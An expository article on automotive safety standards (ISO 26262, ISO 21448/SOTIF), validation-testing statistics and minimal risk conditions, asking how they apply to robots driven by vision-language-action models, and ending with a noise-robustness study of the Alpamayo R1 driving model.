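# Safety of the intended functionality and minimal risk maneuvers as models for general-purpose robots

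## Hazards without faults, and robots driven by learned models

A camera behind a car's windshield can contribute to a crash in two ways. A connector can work loose and cut off the picture, which stops the automatic emergency braking that relies on it. A mechanic can find that fault. Or the camera can work perfectly while the software behind it classifies a road sign as a car, so that the vehicle brakes hard on an open highway with traffic close behind. Somebody may then get hurt even though the camera delivers a good picture, the software runs exactly as written, and the brakes respond to the command, so a mechanic would find no broken part.

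Automotive engineers handle these cases under separate standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The loose connector falls under ISO 26262, which covers functional safety. The misread sign falls under ISO 21448, which covers the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, and uses this example to explain its terms (ISO, 2022). SOTIF means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or technical limits rather than faults in a component. The distinction now matters outside the car industry because a new generation of robots runs on large learned models, which can be wrong even when they have no faults.

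Which of the two standards covers a sensor problem depends on its cause. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the problems of cameras, radar and lidar (a laser rangefinder) this way. Cracked lenses, dead pixels, drifting calibration and bugs in the sensor's firmware count as faults under ISO 26262, while glare, a low sun and fog fall under ISO 21448. The same symptom can have either kind of cause. A lidar with an aging laser diode loses range, and so does a healthy lidar in fog, but only the first has a fault. Causes of both kinds can also act at once, and the paper puts these mixtures in a separate category.

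### What functional safety covers, and what it takes for granted

ISO 26262 descends from IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, including those for railway signals and emergency shutdown. According to teaching slides from the University of Edinburgh, the basic idea is that engineers add safety functions to useful but dangerous equipment to bring the danger down to a tolerable level.

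A safety function is specified by what it must do and how reliably it must do it. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) illustrates both with a pressure vessel. The function is to open a valve within two seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar. Its required reliability is given as one of four safety integrity levels. Level 1 cuts the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and each further level multiplies that range by ten, so level 4 cuts the risk by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. If an accident would otherwise kill one person about every ten years, a function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 lengthens the interval to about 800 years, but doesn't make the accident less deadly when it happens.

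The valve can fail in two ways. Hardware can wear out at random, or a mistake in the software, maintenance or specification can be latent in every copy of the product. IEC calls the second kind of failure systematic.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the current edition of ISO 26262, adapts this scheme to the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. Engineers list the hazards that a malfunction could cause and rate each one by how badly it could injure people, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how well a driver could still control the outcome. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, with D the most stringent, which sets how much care developers must take with that part of the design. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that the rating for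 control already looks awkward for a machine with no driver.

ISO 26262 also rests on a larger assumption, which Koopman and Widen describe as the idea that a system will be safe if it perfectly implements its design intent. The standard deals with malfunctioning behavior, which it defines as failure or unintended behavior measured against the design intent, but its method doesn't check whether the design intent is safe. ISO 21448 states that the ISO 26262 series assumes a safe intended functionality and addresses deviations from it. According to the scope reproduced by BSI, the British standards body, the first edition of ISO 26262 excluded the nominal performance of systems such as adaptive cruise control.

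The assumption is harmless for the pressure vessel because the sensor measures pressure, which is the dangerous quantity, and an engineer can write down in one line what the valve should do at every reading. A camera measures only light, and software has to infer from several million brightness values whether there is a car ahead. Nobody can write down the correct answer for every possible picture, and developers who use machine learning don't try. They train the system on many labeled examples and hope that what it learns also works on the next road. The sensors have limits too. Koopman and Widen mention that some radar pulses never produce a return, that no sensor has infinite range, and that objects can block the view of other objects. A driving system has to be acceptably safe despite these limits, and checking it for faults will not establish that it is.

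ISO concedes that a misread road sign could be called a systematic fault, which functional safety already covers. IEC 61508 counts an incorrect specification as an important source of systematic failure, and IEC cites a study by the British Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents with control systems, in which 44 percent had their primary cause in the specification. ISO still treats such hazards separately because the remedies differ, and I think this is right, or at least useful. A careful reviewer can hope to find a missing requirement for a valve at a desk. Finding the missing requirements for a highway takes long driving, simulation and a deliberate search for odd situations, and the search has no natural end.

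### The basic terms

*Harm* is injury to people or damage to their health; ISO 26262 excludes property damage. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. In the braking car example, the hazard is the sudden braking, not the sign or the software. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. ISO prescribes no formula for combining them, and *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) requires only that risk increase whenever either one does. *Safety* is the absence of unreasonable risk, not of all risk, and what counts as unreasonable depends on what a society finds morally acceptable.

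The two standards share nearly all of this, but they define a hazard differently. In ISO 26262, a hazard arises from *malfunctioning* behavior. ISO 21448 replaces that word with *hazardous*, so under its definition a vehicle can be dangerous while doing exactly what its makers built it to do.

In automotive safety, a *fault* is an abnormal condition that can cause a part or a system to fail. The loose connector is a fault, the missing picture is the resulting error, and the loss of emergency braking is the failure. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows a software engineering vocabulary in which the error comes first and the fault is its manifestation, roughly the reverse of the automotive order. From here on, "fault" has the automotive meaning.

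The misread sign involves no fault in this sense, so ISO 21448 uses other terms. If the developers never listed an uncommon sign among the things the car must handle, the car has an *insufficiency of specification*. If they listed it but the recognition software still confuses it with a vehicle, the car has a *performance insufficiency*. Either can go unnoticed for years until a *triggering condition*, such as this sign at this angle on this highway, activates it.

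A *safe state* is a state in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. Many machines can reach one by switching off, but a car in the fast lane cannot. Engineers of automated vehicles therefore use the term *minimal risk condition* for the state, usually a standstill, that a vehicle seeks when it cannot complete its trip. As Stolte and colleagues argue, this condition is not necessarily safe.

The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of conditions under which a system is specified to operate, such as certain roads, certain weather and a maximum speed. It keeps the safety problem manageable, because developers need to argue that the system is safe only under those conditions. Pilots and drivers traditionally used their judgment to keep a machine within its domain. Koopman and Widen observe that an autonomous system must do this on its own, and must also respond acceptably when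 an unforeseen event takes it outside its domain at short notice.

### What a vision-language-action model is

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a learned model that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into motion. The closely related vision-language model also takes in images and text but typically outputs text, such as a caption or an answer to a question. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes VLAs from vision-language models by their output of robot actions.

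In the setup that *TiPToP* (2026) describes for robot arms, the model receives an instruction, the current images from one or more cameras and the current positions of the robot's joints, and it returns an action. Then the arm moves a little, the cameras deliver new images, and the cycle repeats many times a minute or faster. Many models put out a short run of actions at a time. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) writes this as a conditional probability:

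p(aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊ₖ | oₜ, l)

Here oₜ is what the robot observes at time t, l is the instruction, and the a's are the next k actions. The model represents how likely each possible sequence of actions is, given the observation and the instruction. The expression has no term for safety or for whether the instruction makes sense in the robot's surroundings, so any caution the robot shows has to come from the training data or another part of the system.

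*Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which reports experiments with an industrial arm, lists three parts of a typical VLA. A vision encoder extracts features from the images. A backbone, usually built on a large language model, combines those features with the instruction. An action decoder converts the result into control signals. Developers commonly start with a trained vision-language model and train it further on recordings of robots at work. The original model gives the robot a broad knowledge of objects and words that no collection of robot recordings could supply.

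The older way to build a robot is as a pipeline of separate modules. *TiPToP* is a modern example. Its perception module builds a three-dimensional model of the scene, with a shape and candidate grasps for each object. A planning module then searches for a collision-free sequence of movements, and an execution module carries it out. Engineers can inspect what each module passes to the next. If the robot reaches for the wrong cup, they can check the scene model to see whether it had the cup in the wrong place or the planning module produced a bad plan.

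A VLA has no such intermediate step to examine, or a much less informative one. *Vision-Language-Action Models* lists reduced transparency among the drawbacks of end-to-end design, and this makes hazards harder to analyze. In the road sign example, one can point to the moment when the software labeled a sign as a car, but a VLA that makes the equivalent mistake may never produce a label, only a movement. The difference is smaller for some VLAs. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) describes designs that pair a pretrained vision-language model with a specialized action component, which leaves at least one boundary between components to examine.

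"General-purpose" is a looser term. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) describes the corresponding ability as generalizing across goals and environments without explicit task engineering. A welding robot repeats one program in one cell, whereas a general-purpose robot should be able to clear a table in a kitchen it has never seen and then fold laundry on request, with no engineer preparing either job. It need not have a human shape or succeed at everything. The term describes an aim, which present systems reach to very different degrees. In *Embodied AI in Action*, a paper from a panel of automotive and robotics specialists, Li, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) caution that many systems impress in controlled demonstrations and then struggle in live operation.

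Surveys usually cite RT-2 and OpenVLA as the early models. Among those in use in late 2026, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 is still a widely used base for further training more than a year after its release, according to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a report on an entry in a competition for simulated household robots. π0.5 pairs a vision-language model with a smaller "action expert" that generates the movements. The report also names Nvidia's GR00T and the newer MolmoAct2 as alternatives. The same architecture has also been applied to driving. *When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) examines Alpamayo R1, a driving VLA with ten billion parameters and openly available weights, under ISO 21448.

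For 14 of its tasks, the competition entry used an agent built on GPT-6 Astra, a general model that OpenAI released in September 2026, to control the simulated robot. Such an agent can write control code or choose among skills the robot has already learned, so it is not a VLA, but it raises the same concern about mistakes that happen without a fault.

### Two automotive ideas and the question of transfer

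SOTIF grew out of driver assistance. Once cars could brake or steer based on camera data, they could endanger people without malfunctioning, and ISO 26262 gave manufacturers little guidance on such hazards. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) notes that functional safety does not cover the safety of the intended behavior, and mentions a complementary standard then in development. ISO first published that standard as a preliminary specification, ISO/PAS 21448, in 2019. The full standard followed in June 2022 and extended the scope to every level of driving automation.

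The minimal risk condition came from SAE J3016, a document from the engineering society SAE International that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. A human driver takes over at the lower levels when the automation reaches its limits, but at the higher levels the vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. ISO adopted the concept in ISO 21448, along with the operational design domain.

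Robotics has its own safety standards. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces their history from functional safety, with IEC 61508 and the industrial robot standard ISO 10218, to limits on the force and pressure that a robot may exert on a person working beside it. These limits do a lot to protect a person if the arm bumps into them, but much less if a slow, gentle and fully functional robot hands them the wrong bottle.

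That gap looks like the one ISO 21448 was written to fill. The standard applies where safety depends on situational awareness that comes from complex sensors and algorithms, which describes a kitchen robot well, but it covers only series production road vehicles. Li and colleagues report that safety engineers on their panel wanted to adapt proven methods such as hazard analysis to learning systems rather than discard them. The panel also accepted that nobody can list every scenario in advance.

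It is an open question whether the adaptation works for general-purpose robots. ISO 21448 defines the intended functionality as the *specified* functionality, and a car's specification, even if incomplete, concerns one activity. The owner of a general-purpose robot gives it a task in a sentence, after development is finished. It is unclear what a complete list of insufficiencies and triggering conditions would look like for such a machine, or who could write one. It is also unclear what state the robot should enter when it cannot finish a task. A car can often pull over and stop, but a robot that stops may be holding a pan of hot oil, or standing on two legs that need power to keep it upright.

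## ISO 21448: from a perception limit to an injury

When a car's software mislabels a road sign as a vehicle, several more things have to happen before anyone is injured, and ISO 21448 has a term for each of them. Developers can interrupt this sequence at any step, and most of the work under the standard goes into finding out where they need to.

### The causal chain

In ISO's example, a car's emergency braking reacts to a misread road sign. The chain of events begins with a *triggering condition*, such as the sign's shape or a low sun, or with several conditions that build up gradually. The same sign is harmless to a car that reads signs well, because it activates no *functional insufficiency* in that car.

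The perception system is one element of the car, and ISO calls a wrong result from it an *output insufficiency*. Other elements may still catch the mistake. If the braking software needs a radar to confirm every obstacle and the radar shows an empty lane, the car drives on and its passengers notice nothing. If the software relies on the camera alone, the car brakes for no reason. ISO calls this *hazardous behavior*, a term it applies only at the level of the whole vehicle.

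Needless braking on an empty highway will probably injure nobody. A *hazardous event* occurs only when the hazard coincides with a scenario in which it can cause harm, such as a truck following closely. The truck driver may still brake in time or change lanes, and *harm* follows only if nobody gains sufficient control of the event. ISO treats the close truck and the driver's slow reaction as contributing factors, not the source of the harm. The developers of the braking car therefore can't dismiss the hazard by arguing that the truck should have kept its distance.

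Doing nothing can also be hazardous behavior. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a truck with plates of ice on its load. An automated car behind it can only partly observe the load, so it keeps its usual distance. If a plate falls, it can hit the car and injure the passengers. The falling ice can also trigger a badly specified evasive maneuver, in which the car may hit a vehicle in the next lane, or swerve and roll over. A single icy truck can therefore lead to several injuries by different routes, which complicates the later calculation of risk.

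In this example the hazard is the unadjusted distance. In ISO's own examples the hazard is sometimes the collision, which Putze and colleagues think is usually too late in the chain. Engineers who start the analysis at the distance can consider emergency braking as well as seat belts and airbags, which are the only options if they start at the collision.

ISO 21448 also distinguishes functional insufficiencies by whether they can cause hazardous behavior on their own. In the car that relies on its camera alone, the camera has a *single-point* functional insufficiency, because its weakness leads directly to needless braking once something triggers it. In the car with the confirming radar, the same camera has a *multiple-point* insufficiency, because the car brakes wrongly only if the radar is wrong too. The label therefore depends on the car's architecture. A multiple-point label doesn't guarantee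 much protection, since a large metal sign above the road might look like a vehicle to the camera and return a strong echo to the radar at the same moment.

### Misuse, abuse and attack

People also contribute to accidents, and ISO 21448 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse of a system. Misuse means any use that the manufacturer did not intend, including unintentional behavior. ISO mentions that misuse can result from overconfidence in the system.

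*Direct* misuse can cause the hazardous behavior. If a driver activates a highway function in a city, the car may not react to a stop sign because the function wasn't designed for them. Such misuse counts as a potential triggering condition, alongside glare and odd road signs. *Indirect* misuse leaves the system's behavior unchanged but makes its consequences worse. A driver who falls asleep while the car steers cannot correct its mistakes, and a passenger who unbuckles a seat belt will be injured more severely in a crash.

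ISO gives an example of indirect misuse involving a Level 2 highway assistant, which steers the car and controls its speed but requires the driver to watch it constantly. A camera monitors the driver's attention. Harm can occur only if the driver is inattentive, some condition prevents the camera from detecting this, and another condition makes the car follow a wrong trajectory. The example involves two functional insufficiencies, one in perceiving the road and one in monitoring the driver, and a developer who studied only the road-facing sensors would miss the second.

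ISO 21448 does not cover deliberate abuse, such as altering the system or clearly violating its intended use. It also does not cover cyberattacks, which are handled by ISO/SAE 21434, or component faults, which are handled by ISO 26262. The standard excludes dangers that come directly from the technology, such as eye damage from a lidar beam, and older functions with well-established testing methods, such as airbags and stability control. Remote operators are in scope if their actions can lead to a safety hazard.

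These boundaries depend on the cause of a problem, so they can separate cases that the car's perception system cannot distinguish. Sun-bleached paint on a sign is a triggering condition if it confuses a classifier. If somebody paints a pattern on the sign to confuse the classifier, this is an attack, even though the weakness in the classifier may be identical. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system with a machine learning component, leaves security out entirely because the standard excludes antagonistic attacks.

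### Four areas of scenarios

Work on ISO 21448 began during the revision of ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) sees the originality of the result in its explicit treatment of scenarios that are both unsafe and unknown. The standard sorts all driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
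| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

A scenario's area depends on what the developers know and how their car behaves. An unusual road sign may be in Area 1 (known and not hazardous) for a manufacturer whose car reads it correctly, and in Area 3 (unknown and hazardous) for a competitor.

Developers try to shrink Area 3 by finding hazardous scenarios and Area 2 by making those scenarios safe. When a test car brakes for a sign that nobody had considered, the scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2. The car is no safer yet, but the developers can now work on a fix. If they retrain the classifier and confirm that the car ignores the sign, the scenario moves to Area 1. Test drives also reveal many unforeseen situations that the car handles well, which move from Area 4 to Area 1.

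Developers have to reduce the probability that known hazardous scenarios lead to hazardous behavior, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024). For unknown hazardous scenarios (Area 3), they have to bring the probability down to an acceptable level through a suitable verification and validation strategy. They do not have to eliminate either kind entirely. Nobody can see how large Area 3 is, because a scenario leaves it once developers discover it.

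### Clauses 5 to 13

The working part of the standard has nine clauses. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarizes each clause, and *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes how they form a loop.

The loop starts with specification and design in Clause 5, where developers write down the operational design domain, the use cases, the system design and the driving policy, meaning the rules for which actions the vehicle may take. Under Clause 6 they look for hazards in that specification. They may set a hazardous behavior aside only if each hazard it can cause is either controllable in general or harmless. Needless braking on a highway cannot be set aside, because a driver close behind often cannot avoid a collision, which can injure people. Betschinske and colleagues note that this analysis explicitly extends beyond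 the operational design domain. That partly addresses Koopman and Widen's objection that limiting safety to defined conditions is inadequate for an autonomous vehicle.

For every hazardous behavior that remains, the developers set an acceptance criterion. Under Clause 7, they then search for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions in the planning algorithms, the sensors and the actuators, and for foreseeable misuse. They judge whether the system responds acceptably. As Putze and colleagues quote the standard, the remaining risk has to be lower than the acceptance criteria, and there must be no known scenario that could lead to an unreasonable risk "for specific road users". A car that brakes well for almost everybody but regularly overlooks people in wheelchairs would fail the second condition, even if its average risk were low.

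If the response is not acceptable, the developers change the function under Clause 8, for which ISO lists four kinds of measure.

*System modification* changes the technology. To stop the car from braking for road signs, developers could train the classifier on more signs or add the confirming radar. In a study of lidar-based localization in fog by Cao and colleagues, for example, the vehicle detects poor visibility and adapts the filter that estimates its position.

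*Functional restriction* limits what the function may do. The car could brake more gently at highway speeds until a second sensor has confirmed the obstacle, or switch emergency braking off above a certain speed. Such limits reduce the danger of needless braking, but they also weaken or remove braking when a stationary car really is ahead.

*Handing over authority* gives the driving task back to a person. ISO mentions a sensor blocked by ice as a situation in which the driver needs to respond. At Level 3, where the system drives by itself under limited conditions, the vehicle needs a user who can take over within a suitable time. At Levels 4 and 5, the vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition without a user's help. Handing over would help little with the misread sign, because the sudden braking would be over before anyone could take control.

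*Addressing misuse* includes monitoring the driver, making displays clearer, and preventing the system from being activated in the wrong place. Developers have to check that these measures work, and *Simulation-Based Application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse* (2025) proposes doing so in simulation. Its case study covers drivers who misunderstand what the automated system can do, and it sets out test requirements and criteria for judging whether a countermeasure prevents the resulting misuse.

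Any of these measures changes the specification, so the developers return to Clause 5 and repeat the analysis. This is sensible because a remedy can introduce new hazards. A car that waits for radar confirmation before braking will brake for fewer road signs by mistake, but it may also brake later for a pedestrian. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* shows that developers may have to go back after they assess the expected response to triggering conditions, after they test the known scenarios, or after they look for unknown ones.

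Once the response looks acceptable on paper, developers choose test methods under Clause 9 and justify why they are suitable. Clause 10 covers known scenarios, for which developers test sensing, planning and actuation separately and then the integrated system. Clause 11 covers unknown scenarios, and the recommended methods include exploratory driving on real roads and long-term fleet tests. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), the draft of the standard, labeled these two clauses "Area 2" and "Area 3" in their titles.

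Under Clause 12, manufacturers use the evidence to argue that the function is safe enough, which leads to a recommendation on whether to release it. Clause 13, which was not in the 2019 specification, requires them to monitor their vehicles in use and check, among other things, whether the estimate of the remaining risk at release was accurate.

### How a tolerable risk becomes a number of test hours

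An acceptance criterion defines how much risk is tolerable, but not how to check whether a car meets it. It can be a comparison instead of a number. For a lane keeping assistant, ISO suggests comparing an unwanted steering correction with a gust of side wind, which drivers are known to cope with. Most of the principles ISO recommends for setting criteria are also comparisons. A new system might have to be at least as safe as existing ones, prevent more harm than it causes, add little to the natural death rate, or carry a risk as low as reasonably practicable.

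For emergency braking, an annex to the standard works out a numerical criterion, which Betschinske and colleagues reconstruct. The system exists to prevent rear-end collisions, so it should not brake needlessly more often than human drivers cause such collisions. The average distance between needless brakings should therefore be at least the total distance driven in a year divided by the number of rear-end collisions that year, both taken from traffic statistics.

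In an invented country, vehicles travel 600 billion kilometers a year and have 300,000 rear-end collisions, or one per 2 million kilometers. At an average speed of 50 kilometers per hour, that distance takes 40,000 hours, so the acceptance criterion is a rate r of one needless braking per 40,000 hours. ISO allows a safety factor to make the criterion stricter, which this example leaves out.

The *validation target* is the test result that developers use to argue that the car meets the criterion. Suppose they let test cars drive for T hours and observe no needless braking at all. If the true rate were r, a clean run like this would have the probability e^(−rT), which follows from the Poisson distribution for rare, independent events. The developers want this probability to be no more than 5 percent:

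e^(−rT) ≤ 0.05, and therefore T ≥ −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3/r

With r at one per 40,000 hours, T is 120,000 hours, or 6 million kilometers. A hundred test cars driving eight hours a day would need 150 days. People call this 95 percent confidence, which means that a car with an unacceptable rate would pass the test at most one time in twenty, not that a car that passes has a 95 percent probability of being safe.

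The calculation assumes that the rate of needless braking stays constant, so the developers cannot change the software during the test, and that one needless braking does not make another more likely. It also assumes that the test drives resemble the car's later use in roads, weather and traffic, and that every needless braking is detected. The resemblance is the hardest of these to establish. Six million kilometers in Arizona would include little driving in snow, but the formula gives the same result for them as for six million kilometers in Norway.

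A good car can also easily fail a test that allows no events. If its true rate is half of what the criterion allows, it will still average 1.5 events in 120,000 hours, and it fails with a probability of about 78 percent. The developers can plan from the beginning to tolerate one event, but then the test has to last about 4.7/r, or 190,000 hours. They may not start with the shorter test and extend it after one needless braking until the figures look better. Betschinske and colleagues point out that this would raise the chance of passing an unsafe car above 5 percent.

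### Ways to shorten the test

Most needless braking does not end in a collision, so the criterion is stricter than it has to be. ISO's annex therefore allows developers to split it into factors:

A = R × P(E|HB) × P(C|E) × P(S|C)

Here A is the tolerable rate of harm and R is the tolerable rate of the hazardous behavior (HB). The probabilities are how often the behavior occurs in a dangerous situation (E), how often nobody can control the outcome (C) and how often the result is severe enough to count (S). Suppose a vehicle is close behind in one of ten cases of needless braking, its driver fails to avoid a collision in half of those cases, and every collision is severe enough to count. The product of the probabilities is 1/20, so the car may brake needlessly twenty times as often as it may cause a collision, and the test shortens from 120,000 hours to 6,000.

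Putze and colleagues find three mistakes in this formula. First, the later probabilities should depend on everything that came before, not only on the previous step. Second, the formula assumes that only one hazardous behavior leads to the harm, but there may be several. In the ice plate example, the short distance and the evasive maneuver can both lead to the same injury. Third, the formula takes probabilities from field data as if they were the same for every car. An automated car that prefers highways will follow more trucks than one that avoids them, so its route planning affects how often it encounters falling ice.

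Their corrected version adds up all the routes to a given harm:

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B|T) × P(E|B,T) × P(H|E,B,T)

The sum runs over every known combination of a triggering condition T, a hazardous behavior B and a hazardous event E that can lead to the harm H. This is sounder but much less convenient, because each factor can depend on the particular car, and developers have to validate it or explain why they needn't. The formula also relies on the assumption that harm arises only through identified combinations, so it leaves out Area 3.

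Betschinske and colleagues review ten ways to reduce the driving needed, including this split. One method counts a frequent precursor instead of the rare event. Before a car brakes needlessly, its software must wrongly predict a collision, and most of these wrong predictions never lead to braking because the decision logic rejects them. If developers know what fraction leads to braking, they can estimate the rate of needless braking from the rate of wrong predictions. But estimating that fraction takes a lot of data. Recordings from an older car model might supply the data if developers can show that the new car makes the same kinds of wrong predictions on them. If it doesn't, there is no established way to correct for the difference.

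Another approach uses redundancy. If a function works as long as either of two independent channels works, developers can set a separate, easier target for each channel. The easier targets are justified only if the channels are independent, and a shared weakness can make both fail at once.

The authors found some gap or drawback in each of the ten approaches, though they describe their assessment as subjective. None of the approaches can fully replace driving on real roads. The study was a joint project with the automotive supplier Continental, which also funded it. Its negative result is more credible because Continental would profit from shorter tests.

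### Can anyone count the unknown?

Developers can use statistics to put a limit on the risk from unknown scenarios without listing them. A run of 120,000 hours without needless braking puts an upper limit on the total rate of such braking from all causes, including those no engineer thought of. I know of no desk analysis that could do the same.

The limit is only as reliable as the match between the test and later use, and rare disasters require much more testing. If the criterion were one fatal crash in 200 million kilometers, the same formula would require 600 million kilometers without a fatal crash. Putze and colleagues regard direct proof by mileage as infeasible for automated driving systems. A draft of another standard, ISO/TS 5083, suggests that Level 3 systems need about as much real-world driving as current Level 2 systems. Betschinske and colleagues quote this suggestion but show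 that the usual calculation would lead to a far larger distance. There is no general agreement on how much testing is enough.

ISO deals with this by treating the test result as one part of a larger argument. It describes the standard as a "general argument framework", and under Clause 12 reviewers consider the hazard analysis, the tests of known scenarios and the search for unknown ones together. After the release, the work under Clause 13 is supposed to catch what all of them missed. Relying on that later work is reasonable for needless braking, where early cases may be harmless and give the manufacturer time to react, but it is much less reassuring if the first sign of an unknown scenario is a death.

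Putze and colleagues also criticize how little the standard requires. It contains few statements with "shall", the word that marks a requirement, and these are abstract. The clauses on hazards, triggering conditions and test strategy don't require developers to quantify any risk. This has legal consequences because, they report, a German regulation on autonomous vehicles accepts compliance with ISO 21448 as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment, and a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires auditors to be competent in the standard. A manufacturer could meet the standard with a purely qualitative evaluation, although it would still have to persuade the auditor.

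A more basic defect is that ISO 21448 never defines hazardous behavior, even though it uses the term to define hazards, functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions. A definition based on the standard's own diagrams, as behavior that results from a triggered insufficiency and can lead to a hazard, would be circular because insufficiencies and hazards are already defined in terms of hazardous behavior. Putze and colleagues propose to start from harm, define a hazard as a potential source of harm, and then define hazardous behavior as behavior that can lead to a hazard. A new edition could easily make this correction because nothing in the process has to change.

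Putze and colleagues' complaint about Clause 6 is harder to judge. ISO 26262 grades severity, exposure and controllability in several steps. At this stage, ISO 21448 reduces severity and controllability to a yes or no and drops exposure, which they call a regression. Dropping exposure seems defensible because it prevents developers from dismissing a hazard early on as too rare to matter, and the standard lets developers consider exposure when they set test targets in Clause 9. The simplified view of controllability is more worrying. A hazard that is controllable "in general" may still injure somebody occasionally, and if the hazardous behavior poses no other danger, nobody has to analyze it further.

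### What the research literature adds

*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) reviews evidence on how engineers apply these ideas to automated driving. It covers 51 papers from 2018 to 2023, selected from 1,014 search results by excluding duplicates, off-topic papers and papers of insufficient quality.

According to the review, successful measures are associated with three factors: risk assessment and mitigation, system design, and testing and validation. This is not very informative because it nearly repeats the standard's own list of clauses. The main challenges are unknown scenarios, human factors, sensor limits and system complexity. Patel and colleagues identify two gaps in the research. Few papers examine driver behavior, and there are no common criteria for evaluating whether a measure works, so teams testing similar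 measures can get results that can't be compared.

The limitations reported in the reviewed papers are perhaps more useful. A system that monitors whether a car is leaving its operational design domain had not been tried in real traffic. A method for combining safety analysis with simulation was based on a single emergency braking case. A study of how weather affects object recognition covered only fog, and several analyses relied on an accident database limited to Germany. Much of this literature proposes methods and demonstrates them on one example, so engineers have many tools to choose from but little evidence about which ones prevent injuries.

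The review leaves out preprints that haven't been peer reviewed, although much machine learning work first appears in them, and its selection ends in 2023. A supplement on papers from 2024 partly makes up for this. It includes an experiment in which language models drafted safety goals for a hazard analysis, with some inaccuracies that required human oversight. It also includes a proposal to extend ISO 21448 to the signals automated vehicles use to communicate with people outside.

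### The revision

ISO has begun to revise the standard. ISO's page for *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) lists its status as 90.92, "to be revised", and the Serbian standards register dates that status to October 14, 2025. *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, gives the same day as the start of the revision and lists the ISO working group on functional safety as responsible.

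The new edition is at an early stage. The Serbian register's entry for the draft, also titled ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, shows that study of a working draft began on July 3, 2026. Several rounds of comments and votes normally follow, and the 2022 edition remains current until ISO publishes the new one. ISO's French project page for the second edition, *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*, repeats the existing scope, which is limited to series production road vehicles and excludes mopeds.

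## A learned driving model measured against the standard

Developers of the car that brakes for a misread road sign can count how often its classifier confuses signs with vehicles. A driving VLA may not produce such labels, so to find its triggering conditions, developers mostly have to alter the camera images and see what happens to its planned path. Priyadershi and Frtunikj, both at Nvidia, did this with Alpamayo R1, the company's openly available driving model.

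The paper aims to supply two entries for the operational design domain under ISO 21448: how much image noise the model tolerates in each kind of maneuver, and how far it goes wrong above that level. Automotive safety standards don't yet cover planners of this kind, and the paper describes its analysis as exploratory, not as a compliance procedure.

### The test

Alpamayo R1 receives images from several cameras along with the car's recent motion. It writes a short explanation of what it will do and why, for example that it will slow down because the car ahead is braking. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, calls this style of explanation a "chain of causation". The model also plots 64 waypoints for the car over the next 6.4 seconds.

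The test used 1,996 clips of real driving from a public Nvidia dataset. Priyadershi and Frtunikj ran the model on each clip once with clean images and once under each of eight perturbations, for a total of 15,968 clip-perturbation pairs. Four of the perturbations add random noise to every pixel, with a standard deviation σ of 10, 30, 50 or 70. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026), their earlier paper on the same data, compares σ = 10 to ordinary camera noise and σ = 70 to a severe case in low light. Of the other four perturbations, two make the images much darker or brighter, and two add light or dense fog.

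The main measure is the average displacement error (ADE):

ADE = (1/T) Σₜ ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖

Here p̂ₜ is the position the model predicts at step t, pₜ is where the recorded car was, and T is 64. On clean images the error averages 2.00 meters, compared with 6.32 meters for a forecast that the car will continue straight ahead at its current speed. The measure treats the human driver's path as correct, so a path that brakes a little earlier scores badly even though it may be safe.

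### When the error exceeds the budget

Priyadershi and Frtunikj allow the average error to rise by less than 15 percent over its clean value. A maneuver's noise threshold is the highest tested σ that stays within this budget. For all clips together it is 50, but the maneuvers differ:

| Maneuver | Clips | Clean error | Noise threshold (σ) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging right around an obstacle | 7 | 1.94 m | 30 | 30–70 |
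| Lane keeping | 213 | 1.31 m | 50 | 10–70 |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 1.75 m | 50 | 30–70 |
| Passing | 177 | 1.54 m | 70 | 30–70 |
| Turning right | 40 | 3.11 m | 70 | 50–70 |
| Stop signals | 302 | 2.47 m | 70 | 50–70 |
| Intersections | 344 | 2.12 m | 70 | 50–70 |

The remaining 438 clips fit none of these categories. The paper concludes that a single limit of 50 is needlessly strict for four of the six maneuvers with at least 30 clips. The true thresholds for those four may be above 70, where the test ended.

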